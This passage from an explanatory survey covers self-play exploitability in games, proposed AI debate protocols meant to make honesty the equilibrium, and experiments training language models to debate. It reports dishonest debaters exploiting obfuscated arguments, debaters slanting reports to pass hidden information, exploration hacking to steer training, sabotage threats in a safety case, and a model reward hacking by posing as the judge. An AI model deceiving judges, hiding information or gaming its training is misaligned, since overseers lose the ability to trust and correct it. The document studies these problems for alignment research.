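With the convolutional network ruled out, Tseng and colleagues see self-play as a likely cause, but they did not test this by training a strong Go program another way. They also do not rule out a problem with deep learning more generally.

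In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, Wu argues that the network misjudges many ring positions because rings rarely arise in self-play and what it learns from ordinary fights does not carry over well enough. There are very many kinds of ring, depending on their size, the groups inside and outside them, and how close each group is to capture. An adversary tends to find one or two flaws, after which its training gives it little incentive to find others, so fixing those may leave most of the rest.

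A mistake in positions that almost never come up has almost no effect on the average result of self-play, so training hardly corrects it. The same problem arises with a one-in-a-million prompt. Both players are also the same network, so if it misjudges rings, it won't try to exploit them as the attacker and won't lose games over them as the defender.

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, looked for similar errors in games small enough for a solver to find the best moves. Their self-play program for Connect Four chose a best move 79% of the time in its own games, but only 59% of the time in 56 randomly generated positions. None of its 60 test games was free of mistakes. (The solver prefers faster wins, so some of these mistakes may only have delayed a win.)

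They then added the solver's best moves to the training data. In Chomp, players take turns biting pieces off a rectangular board and must avoid a poisoned corner. After this change, the program played 60 games against itself on a 10-by-11 board without a mistake, but it still chose a wrong move in 6 of 35 random positions. Checking only the program's own games would have missed these errors.

### Keeping a population of opponents

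In plain self-play, a network trains against its latest version. Fictitious play instead computes a best response to the average of all earlier strategies, then adds that response to the average. Opponents that exploit an old weakness stay in the average, so that weakness still lowers a new strategy's payoff. In two-player zero-sum games with finitely many strategies, the exploitability of the average goes to zero.

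Like the algorithm of Oliehoek and colleagues, double oracle keeps a list of strategies. At each step, it finds an equilibrium of the game restricted to that list and adds a best response to it. Suppose the list for rock-paper-scissors starts with only rock. The best response is paper. In the game with only rock and paper, the equilibrium is to play paper, and the best response to that is scissors. With all three on the list, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no new strategy does better. In a finite game, the method always ends at an equilibrium because there are only finitely many strategies to add, but it may have to add an enormous number first.

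Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) use networks trained by reinforcement learning in place of exact best responses, which weakens the guarantee. If training never finds the ring attack, PSRO never adds it to the list, and the final mixture can be just as vulnerable to it as KataGo was. *ApproxED* (2023), which trains players to minimize an estimate of their own exploitability, depends on learned best responses in the same way.

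The nine-round defense in Go was already close to a population method, because the defender's training data kept games from all the earlier rounds. Nine approximate best responses were too few to remove the weakness, and the attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defenses. Tseng and colleagues suggest that finding varied attacks with less computation, or using methods such as PSRO, might eventually remove it, but they did not test this.

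### Minimizing regret at every decision

Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) works on each decision point separately and doesn't need a list of opponents. It records how much better each alternative would have done, weighted by how likely chance and the opponent were to bring the game to that point, then shifts towards the alternatives with the most regret. Low regret at every decision point implies low regret in the whole game, so by the identity in the previous section, the average strategy approaches an equilibrium.

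*Approximate exploitability* reports that CFR+, a variant of CFR, brought exploitability in Leduc poker down to about $10^{-5}$ in 1,000 passes through the game. Libratus, a program that used CFR, beat professionals at a much larger form of poker. But winning does not imply low exploitability in poker either. The same paper notes that a simple search method could exploit a surprising number of winners of the annual computer poker competition.

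Basic CFR has to visit every decision point, which is impossible in very large games. Versions that train neural networks on sampled games can get very noisy feedback or poor coverage of the positions that matter. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) compared one such version, along with deep-learning versions of fictitious play and double oracle, with ordinary policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of actions that turned out well.

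One of the policy-gradient methods, magnetic mirror descent, updates the policy at each decision point to

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[q(a)]-\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)-\frac{1}{\eta}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t).$$

Here $q(a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$, and $\rho$ is a reference policy, such as one that gives every action the same probability. The $\alpha$ term pulls the policy towards the reference and counteracts cycling, like the penalties in the previous section. The last term keeps each update small. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, has parts with similar effects.

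Rudolph and colleagues wrote programs that compute exact exploitability for liar's dice and for four versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. These games have between 6 and 27 million situations in which a player may have to act. Across 7,000 training runs, policy-gradient methods reached the lowest exploitability overall, though a version of fictitious play sometimes matched them. PSRO mostly did badly, although it found exact equilibria in some runs of one Hex game. A neural version of CFR was never competitive.

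This is evidence that self-play can work well with enough pressure towards randomness, and that earlier researchers may have tuned it badly. It is weaker evidence against population methods, as Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge. They tested only one algorithm from each family, including the original PSRO instead of its many successors, and stopped every run after ten million steps, although preliminary experiments suggested that exploitability was still falling at that point. Their games are also tiny compared with Go, so there are fewer positions in which a flaw could go unnoticed.

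### Strong play in games too large to check

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, with more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DeepNash, which uses regularized self-play designed to approach a Nash equilibrium. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), DeepNash ranked third among the expert players on the Gravon games platform and won almost every match against earlier programs. In Rudolph and colleagues' comparison, its training method sometimes came close to the policy-gradient methods but usually did worse.

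*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduces Ataraxos, which combines regularized self-play with search during the game. It starts training with a strong penalty and large updates, then gradually reduces both together. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. He had three weeks to study its play and a cash bonus for each win or draw, and he knew the program would not adapt to him.

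Simpler methods can also produce very strong players. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used plain policy-gradient self-play to train an agent for a real-time strategy game with hidden information. The agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, and finished first in all ten weekly rankings of a public ladder. A running average of the network's weights consistently played better than the latest weights, although theorems about average strategies don't cover averages of weights.

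Niemeijer's series tests exploitability better than an ordinary match because he was looking for weaknesses in a fixed opponent. But he played only twenty games, and a trained adversary can play far more. KataGo had also beaten strong opponents, and people had studied it for years before a trained adversary found the ring attack. Training an adversary against Ataraxos would be a much harder test of whether its regularized training brought it close to equilibrium.

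## Debate rules under which honesty is the equilibrium

A Go player near equilibrium is a strong player, because the rules determine who wins. But a judge picks the winner of a debate, so strong play might consist of persuasive lies. Whether honesty wins depends on the rules of the debate. Since 2018, researchers have proposed several sets of rules and proved that honest debaters can win under them.

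### One line of argument

Irving and colleagues illustrate their game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. They go on until one of them has no reply that would change the judge's mind.

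The full case for either place is a large tree of points, objections and replies. The judge sees only one path through it, but because both debaters chose their moves to win, that path is evidence about the whole tree, just as one game between two strong Go players is evidence about their opening moves. This works only if debaters can't change the subject. If Alice responded to Bali by proposing Hawaii, she would lose for abandoning Alaska.

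The central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. This is plausible partly because a liar has to defend every part of a false story, while the opponent needs to find only one weak point. Irving and colleagues regard the claim as empirical, but they also show what would follow from ideal play.

### What a limited judge can decide

For their theorem, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of its input length. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

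Without debaters, this judge can answer the questions in the class P, which are those that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve alone. If one debater offers a piece of evidence $x$, the judge can answer any question in NP, where a solution may be hard to find but is easy to check. For example, finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but multiplying them together to check them is easy. If Alice offers $x$ and Bob then replies with $y$, Alice can win on question $q$ when

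$$\exists x\;\forall y\;\; H(q,x,y)=1,$$

which means that she has a statement that survives every possible reply. Each further statement adds another "there exists" or "for all". If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

The proof uses a standard theorem that turns any PSPACE question into a formula $\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\dots)=1$ with polynomially many variables. Alice chooses the values after each $\exists$, and Bob chooses the values after each $\forall$. Alice has a winning strategy if the formula is true, and Bob has one if it is false.

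For example, suppose Alice claims there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are actually 172. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two numbers must add up to 173, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice splits it again, and after ten rounds a single number is left. The judge only has to check that Alice's counts add up in each round and test whether the last number is prime. The same debate over all numbers of up to 100 digits takes only 333 rounds.

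Bob's job is much harder because he needs to know the true count in each half. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite would need around $10^{50}$ steps for numbers of that size, so they present the theorem as an analogy and don't expect trained models to solve every problem in PSPACE.

### Debates that are too short

A human judge's patience limits how long a debate can be. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study the effect of this limit. They call a debate truth-promoting if the winning answer is true at every Nash equilibrium, whatever the state of the world.

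In their simplest model, the world is a long list of features, and the answer to the question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. The debaters state their answers and then take turns revealing features, $N$ each. They can't lie about a feature because the judge could check it. The judge updates on each revelation by the rules of probability, but ignores that the debaters chose what to reveal. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins by however much closer it is.

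If the answer depends on at most $N$ features, the debate is truth-promoting, because either debater alone can reveal all of them. With one more relevant feature, the outcome can be as wrong as possible. Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question that are problematic for debate.

Some questions are unfair to one side. Suppose a claim is true only if ten conditions hold, each with a prior probability of one half, and all ten do. If each debater can reveal five features, the honest side establishes five conditions, while the other side reveals irrelevant facts. The judge then gives the claim a probability of 1/32. Debaters who foresee this will both answer 1/32 at equilibrium, although the claim is true.

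Other debates are unstable. If the answer depends on whether the number of features present is even or odd, any feature still hidden could reverse it. With a suitable prior, the judge is very confident after every statement but changes sides each time.

A debater can also stall by raising an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. The judge's estimate drops sharply until the opponent uses a turn to present the solution, and enough of these distractions can take up the whole debate.

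When the order of speaking matters, the equilibrium answers fill an interval, and the worst of them is wrong by at least half the interval's width. So if swapping the order changes the result a lot, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting. This test misses some failures, including the example with ten conditions, where the order makes no difference.

Independent pieces of evidence cause fewer problems, because each one multiplies the judge's odds by a fixed factor. Each debater presents the strongest evidence first, and the equilibrium answer is unique, but it can still be wrong. Suppose the judge starts at even odds, ten facts each double the odds in favor of a claim, and five facts each triple the odds against it. All the evidence together gives odds of 1,024 to 243 in favor of the claim, or a probability of 81%. But if each side can present only three facts, the odds are 8 to 27,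 or a probability of 23%.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

A different problem arises in long debates, where the honest debater may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem and reports that dishonest debaters could often exploit it in debates between people.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime without revealing its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number $X$ and none above $X$ except itself. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but he would have to factor the number to say which one, and to keep doing so as Alice splits the range further. If he guesses, he will almost certainly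 end up in a range where Alice's claim is true, and lose.

Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either. She built the argument with no more computing power than Bob has, so giving both debaters the same abilities doesn't help.

A judge might see through this trick, since Bob could explain that finding factors is known to be hard. Barnes and Christiano were more worried about physics questions, where they could construct arguments of this kind for every problem they were studying. To build one, the dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the false answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true otherwise. The debater asserts it, argues that it supports the answer, and then defends it in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

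A dishonest argument of this kind looks much like an honest one to the judge. An honest argument can also be long and depend on every step, and a dishonest opponent can say that it must contain an error somewhere. In one of the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano laid out, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to favor the honest side.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that debaters with limited computing power cannot reach PSPACE. If the debaters run in polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, where a checker who may use random numbers can verify a complete written argument of polynomial length. They point out that this excludes much of what experts know, because an expert may be right to feel 90% sure of something without being able to explain why in steps a layperson could check.

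They do think two kinds of argument remain safe. Some are small enough that the debaters can find any flaw, and others are robust enough that the conclusion is wrong only if many steps are wrong. Later protocols have built on both.

### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires one debater, Alice, to write down her complete argument. If it has $T$ steps, her opponent, Bob, reads all of them and names one that he thinks is wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. An honest debater needs about $T\log T$ units of computation, while the number of human judgments stays constant as $T$ grows. For a thousand-page contract, a person might have to read only one disputed passage.

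This version relies on cross-examination, in which a debater has to answer questions through separate copies of itself that can't coordinate. Without cross-examination, Alice states where the computation stood halfway through, Bob picks the half he disputes, and they repeat this until one step is left. The judge's work then grows with the memory the computation uses.

Obfuscation doesn't work here because every step is written out and a person could check any one of them, so Bob can find the flaw by going through them all. Honesty is a dominant strategy because the debater arguing for the truth can win with one fixed strategy on every question and against every opponent, including one with unlimited computing power. However, the protocol covers only arguments short enough for the debaters to write out in full.

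The protocol also has a version for judgments that vary from person to person. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves one out because of a flaw in its methods. She has to estimate what share of people would agree that the study is flawed, say three quarters. If Bob disputes her estimate, a number of people judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to what she estimated.

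Random steps give a debater a way to cheat, a problem Irving and colleagues had left open. Alice could choose the outcome of every random step so that each looks plausible but the final result is extremely improbable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prevent this by making the debaters draw each outcome together. Each supplies a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and the protocol adds the two and keeps the fractional part. If either number is truly random, so is the outcome.

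The number of human judgments in this version grows like $K^2$, where $K$ measures how much small shifts in people's judgments can change the final conclusion. It doesn't depend on $T$, but the constants in the published protocol are very large. Even at $K=1$, Alice's stated share has to be accurate to within about one part in 600, and checking that takes about 20 million judgments of the disputed step. A better analysis might reduce this number a lot. The honest side is also guaranteed only a 60% chance of winning, so the debaters would have to repeat the debate to get a reliable verdict.

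### Estimating where the error might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* deals with arguments too long to write out. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into $q$ sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each sub-claim is true, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then chooses a sub-claim where she thinks Bob's probability is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that sub-claim down in turn. After $d$ levels, a human judges the last claim.

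Alice earns points when Bob's estimates for the smaller claims contradict his estimate for the larger one in the direction she predicted. At the last level, she earns points if human judgment contradicts his estimate in that direction. The points at stake grow at each level, so an honest Alice who loses points early can win them back when later levels expose Bob's errors.

Suppose Alice breaks a false claim into ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which one. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, and Bob's estimate for it will be off by only 0.1. If she does this again at the next level, he will be off by about 0.01. She earns very little, because she would have to find a flaw to show that Bob was badly wrong.

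Bob could use the same tactic against a true claim, by expressing a little doubt about every part of it. The protocol therefore works for honest provers only if their arguments are stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer changes with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. If a conclusion needs all of its $q$ sub-claims to be true, $\rho$ is as large as $q$. A true argument that is not stable enough will usually lose. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* presents this as an error on the side of safety, and suggests leaving mathematical claims, which tend to be fragile, to formal proof checkers. (The July 2026 version corrects an error in the original main theorem, which had defined stability differently.)

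If the debaters can answer all the sub-claims and the argument is stable on nearly every question, the theorem guarantees that Alice answers almost all questions correctly at every Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice as leader. It also covers play that is very close to equilibrium. With $\rho=4$ and $d=3$, Alice is right on more than 95% of questions if both players are within 0.00004 of optimal play, with a full point at stake in the last round. The guarantee is an average over questions, so she could be wrong every time on a few of them.

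Alice has to be the leader because Bob's strategy depends on hers. The proof fixes Alice's strategy and starts Bob with uniform guesses. Whenever some test within Alice's abilities can tell Bob's estimates from the truth, the proof adjusts the estimates to defeat that test. After a limited number of adjustments, no such test is left. Nobody could run this procedure, since it uses the true answers. The proof shows that a good Bob exists and isn't much more complex than Alice, but training would have to find him another way. He has to keep track of every combination of answers to the $q$ sub-claims, and the bound on his size grows like $2^{3q}$, which is about a billion for ten sub-claims and more than $10^{89}$ for 99.

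### Ruling out fragile arguments

Li and colleagues' October 2026 protocol uses the same notion of stability in a simpler way. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and states an answer to each. Bob first checks how many errors it would take to overturn her conclusion, and if the number is too small, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way.

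Suppose a conclusion is true if most of the 99 papers on a subject support it, and Alice says that 66 of them do. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 papers support it, so Alice must have misreported at least 17 of her 66. The probability that she misreported a paper chosen at random from the 66 is at least $17/66$, or slightly more than 1/4. Bob doesn't need to know anything about the papers, because Alice can't lie about the conclusion without lying about many of them.

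The chance of catching her depends on the size of the majority she claims. The last column gives the average number of runs needed to catch her in a three-level debate if she claims the same majority at each level.

| Papers Alice claims, out of 99 | False ones if her conclusion is false | Bob's chance of picking a false one | Average runs at depth 3, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | at least 1 | 2% | 125,000 |
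| 55 | at least 6 | 11% | 770 |
| 66 | at least 17 | 26% | 59 |
| 90 | at least 41 | 46% | 11 |

If the rules require a chance of at least 1/4, Alice has to claim at least 66 papers. If she has only 65 honest ones, she loses even though she is right.

For other kinds of argument, Bob chooses by solving a linear program, which computers can do efficiently if it isn't too large. He gives each sub-claim a weight $t_i\ge 0$, making the sum of the weights as small as possible while ensuring that every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has total weight at least 1. He then picks sub-claim $i$ with probability $t_i/\sum_j t_j$. The smallest sum is the fractional block sensitivity of the argument, and the rules require it to be at most $\rho$. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false answers form a set that would overturn it, so their weights add up to at least 1 and Bob picks one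 of them with probability at least $1/\rho$. In the example, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of $1/17$, so the sum is about 3.9.

Suppose that the verdict on each paper depends on a majority of 99 smaller claims, and each of those on a majority of 99 even smaller ones. Checking everything would take $99^3=970{,}299$ human judgments. A single run of the debate needs only one human judgment and, if Alice is lying, catches her with probability at least $1/4^3=1/64$. Over 191 runs, the chance of catching her at least once is over 95%.

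If Alice is right and can defend her claim with a stable argument, she wins every run by answering honestly, whatever Bob does. If she is wrong, Bob's procedure catches her with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$, whatever she does. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for both, and the guarantee holds for each question separately. For a simple rule like majority vote, Bob could be an ordinary program, so only Alice would need training.

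The number of runs per question matters for training. If Alice plays a single run, a lie reduces her expected payoff by as little as 1/64 of a win. The $\varepsilon/\delta$ bound of the previous section then allows an Alice within 0.01 of her best response to lie on up to 64% of questions. If she plays 191 runs and loses if she is caught in any of them, a lie reduces her expected payoff by at least 0.95 of a win, and the bound falls to about 1%.

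Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. They treat an honest Bob and the judge as a single checker who sees Alice's whole tree of claims and can look up any human judgment. If every step of the argument has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$, then for any checker, some other set of human judgments reverses the conclusion but differs only where the checker is unlikely to look. To be right at least 95% of the time, the checker needs at least $0.9\,\rho^d$ judgments, which is 58 for $\rho=4$ and $d=3$. This bound is consistent with the constant number of judgments in doubly-efficient debate, where Bob has to work through the entire argument and predict human judgments himself.

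| Protocol | Questions covered | Cost | When honesty wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate (2018) | All of PSPACE | One polynomial-time decision by the judge; unlimited computation by the debaters | Always, with perfect play |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | Those with an argument short enough to write out | A constant number of human judgments, or about $K^2$ if judgments vary | Dominant strategy, on every question |
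| Prover-estimator debate (2025) | Those with a stable argument whose parts the prover can answer | One human judgment per debate, and about $\rho^d$ debates for a useful training signal | Stackelberg equilibrium, on average over questions |
| Sensitivity-based debate (2026) | The same | One human judgment per run, and a multiple of $\rho^d$ runs | Dominant strategy, on every question |

### Many ways to be honest

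A debate can have more than one dominant strategy. If several honest arguments always win, the payoff gives a debater no reason to prefer one to another, even though they may affect the listener differently. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* gives the example of a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe. The debater can do this with accurate evidence chosen to suggest that the owner neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about. The judge reaches the correct verdict but also forms a belief about the owner that the debate never tested.

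The paper analyzes doubly-efficient debate with varying human judgments, where the rules have to allow for small errors in the probabilities a debater reports. A debater can use this margin to lean its reports slightly one way. No single report is far enough off to lose the debate, but over many rounds the pattern can reveal a good deal about something unrelated to the question. Letting the opponent challenge a series of reports that all lean the same way is a partial remedy. It limits how far a debater can lean without losing, but it makes more work for the judge and doesn't stop debaters from passing on information in other ways, such as through their choice among several correct answers.

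A proof that honesty is the equilibrium establishes what the verdict will be but leaves much of the debater's behavior open. In sensitivity-based debate, Alice may have several stable arguments to choose from, and the rules don't favor any of them. Her choice depends on whatever else her training has taught her to prefer.

### Human judgment as an oracle

The three later protocols treat human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers any sufficiently simple question. In their theorems, the correct answer is the one that follows from the oracle's answers. If people are wrong about the basic facts, a debater who is honest in this sense will repeat their mistakes.

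Random mistakes by the judge can also hurt an honest debater. If the judge gives the wrong verdict on 1% of final claims, an honest Alice has only about a 15% chance of surviving all 191 required runs. The rules could instead allow her a few losses, since she would lose 1% of runs and a liar at least 2.5%. Telling these rates apart with 95% confidence takes about 800 runs if the mistakes are independent.

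Systematic mistakes are worse than random ones because repetition doesn't average them out, and a debater can look for them. If most people share a misconception, Alice can build her argument to end on it. A majority vote among judges, which Irving and colleagues suggest as a remedy for bias, helps only if the judges make different mistakes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can tolerate an oracle that is wrong on some set of questions.

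The final claim also has to be one that a person can judge without the rest of the debate. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, which narrows to a single inference full of terms the judge has never seen. The judge can sometimes follow the logic anyway. For example, if two things are each unique, something defined only in terms of them is unique too, whatever they are. But Irving and colleagues wonder whether a debater could slip in a step that looks logical but contains a hidden flaw.

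Li and colleagues see the assumption that human judgment is a black box as the main obstacle to better protocols. Some of the strongest results about checking computations depend on access to the computation's code, and we have no such code for human judgment. Li and colleagues leave open whether a weaker assumption about how people judge would be enough for better protocols.

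## Training language models to debate

Even if honesty is the equilibrium of a debate, a trained model may not play it. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what else a developer would have to show in a safety case, which is the reasoning and evidence for believing that a particular use of a system is safe.

### From the equilibrium to the deployed model

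Their example is an AI agent that does research for an AI company in an offline data center. Developers send it a question, it works for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper, and then they reset the data center. Buhl and colleagues want to rule out sabotage, such as faked results. Their argument needs four claims:

- Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium of the debate game.
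- Near any such equilibrium, the model is wrong on at most a small share of questions.
- That share stays small after deployment, because the agent's answers and actions still go to debate and the developer keeps retraining it on the results.
- The agent can't do serious damage with so few errors.

The theorems in the previous section support only the claim about error rates near equilibrium, and only if human judges are mostly right about the smallest sub-claims.

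Buhl and colleagues treat every error as if the agent had chosen it to do the most harm. They argue that sabotaging a paper would take several bad actions in one run, which a low error rate makes unlikely. But an average error rate of 1% could mean that every action is bad in one run out of a hundred, so the developer also needs evidence that errors don't cluster within runs.

The claim about training has the least support. A developer can observe that rewards have stopped improving, which suggests that training has settled somewhere. To argue that it has settled at a global equilibrium, Buhl and colleagues note that algorithms can quickly solve Stackelberg games small enough to write out as a table, but they acknowledge that debate is not such a game. Li and colleagues cite more relevant work from 2023, in which Chen and others designed algorithms that efficiently learn the equilibrium of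 a debate game, even with exponentially many strategies, while limiting the judge's effort. But a guarantee for a specially designed algorithm doesn't automatically carry over to gradient training of a language model.

### Moves that a model never tries

Reinforcement learning can reinforce a move only if the model sometimes makes it. Suppose Alice can answer a question honestly or lie, and Bob can either object vaguely or look for a specific flaw. The table shows Alice's chance of winning.

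| | Bob objects vaguely | Bob looks for a specific flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is honest | 60% | 60% |
| Alice lies | 70% | 20% |

Looking for a flaw is a dominant strategy for Bob, and honesty is Alice's best response to it. But if Bob initially looks for a flaw only once in ten million debates, and training lasts for a million debates, there is about a 90% chance that he never looks for one. In that case, Alice learns to lie, Bob keeps objecting vaguely, and her win rate levels off at 70%. A developer would see stable rewards, although the duality gap is 0.5. Training can also get stuck if Alice never tries the honest answer. She then keeps lying and loses 80% of debates to a Bob who finds the flaws.

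The dominant strategy doesn't help here because Bob can't learn it until he finds it. Li and colleagues' own protocol avoids this problem when an ordinary program can play Bob, but Alice would still have to discover honest arguments that are stable enough.

A model might also avoid a move on purpose, so that training doesn't reinforce it. Buhl and colleagues consider this behavior, called exploration hacking, the main way that training could settle on the wrong strategy, though they call this mostly a hunch. Their safety case assumes an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up much higher rewards, but they don't yet know how to get one. One of their ideas is to freeze Alice and train Bob further. If Alice's reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't holding back a better strategy. But as with the attacks on chess programs, a failed attack is weak evidence if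 Bob never tries the winning move either.

Brown, Kirch and colleagues experimented with small models that initially gave wrong answers on certain topics. They found that weaker judges and longer debates can both slow the training that removes this behavior.

### Debates without training

Many experiments have tested whether debate helps a weaker judge without training the debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave two copies of a language model a science-fiction story and a question about it. The copies defended different answers for three rounds and could quote from the story, which the judge couldn't read. For comparison, other judges questioned a single advocate, who defended the wrong answer half the time.

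In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known developments in science and technology, without hiding any information from the judges. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic.

| Judges | Correct without help | Correct after one advocate | Correct after a debate |
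|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, story hidden (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People, story hidden (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| People, nothing hidden (Carro and colleagues) | 41% | 49% | 58% |

(In the last row, the people who heard one advocate had started at 51%, so the advocate didn't help them.)

Khan and colleagues also made debaters more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate when a single advocate became more persuasive. In a tournament among 20 debaters, defending the right answer was an advantage, and the advantage was larger for better debaters. This is expected if lying is harder than refuting a lie. However, choosing among samples finds only arguments the model already produces fairly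 often, so these results don't show what training would produce.

Some of the benefit came from the quotations, which gave judges evidence they otherwise lacked. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) extended these tests to math, coding and logic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate had little or no effect on those tasks when the judge could see everything the debaters saw.

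Elasky and colleagues looked for the conditions under which debate helps. In their experiments, one model solved a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. They scored judges on a 100-point scale that gives correct and incorrect solutions equal weight. Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points over hearing only the solver in three of five pairings of models, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at recognizing correct solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Neither condition held in the other two pairings, where debate made no difference. Five pairings is a small sample, and the three successes also involved the most capable models. Elasky and colleagues' *When does debate help a weak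 judge?* (2026), which adds math problems, concludes that the judge has to be above a certain level of capability for debate to help.

Carro and colleagues found mixed results even with quite capable models as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop may be due to chance.

The human judges' 58% accuracy is a clear improvement on 41%, but it would make a noisy training signal, because a debater defending the falsehood would still win about 42% of the time. The $\varepsilon/\delta$ bound requires honesty to have an advantage on every question, and with an average of 58%, the false side could still usually win on many questions. In another of Carro and colleagues' experiments, combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65%.

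### Training by self-play

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to debate both sides of questions about stories hidden from the judge. At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the judge's confidence at the end of the debate determined which was better. Training then made the better speech more likely relative to the other.

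Arnesen and colleagues' final model won 67% of its debates against other checkpoints, compared with 31% for the starting model. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points, although the training never used the correct answers. Training single advocates to persuade the same judge didn't raise its accuracy.

Refutation seems to have played little part in this. Judges were just as accurate after one round as after two, even though neither debater could see the other's argument in the first round. After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story. The experiment therefore supports the claim that better debaters lead to better verdicts, but it hardly tests whether a debater can expose a lie.

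### Reinforcement learning with a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained more capable models on harder questions and hid nothing from the judge. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model, rather than a person, scores the responses. Reward hacking means getting high scores by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

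Alice, a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, solves a competition math problem. Bob, which shares Alice's weights but has a different prompt, writes a critique. A weaker model, whose weights stay fixed, reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is $r$, the share of votes that the answer is correct, and Bob's is $1-r$. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

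When Alice trained without Bob, her accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, even as her reward kept rising. Well before the halfway point, about 90% of her solutions contained comments in which she posed as the judge or as Bob. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there, and the judge's ability to recognize correct answers held roughly steady. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that result and Alice's peak without Bob. The stable accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

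This game has no sub-claims, so the theorems about debate protocols don't cover it. It also doesn't reward Bob for honesty. One version of his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, but he learned to attack nearly all of them because that earned him reward. In a companion post of the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that they accept this because only Alice's first answer would be deployed. Like the leader in a Stackelberg game, Alice needs a solution that stands up to whatever Bob writes next.

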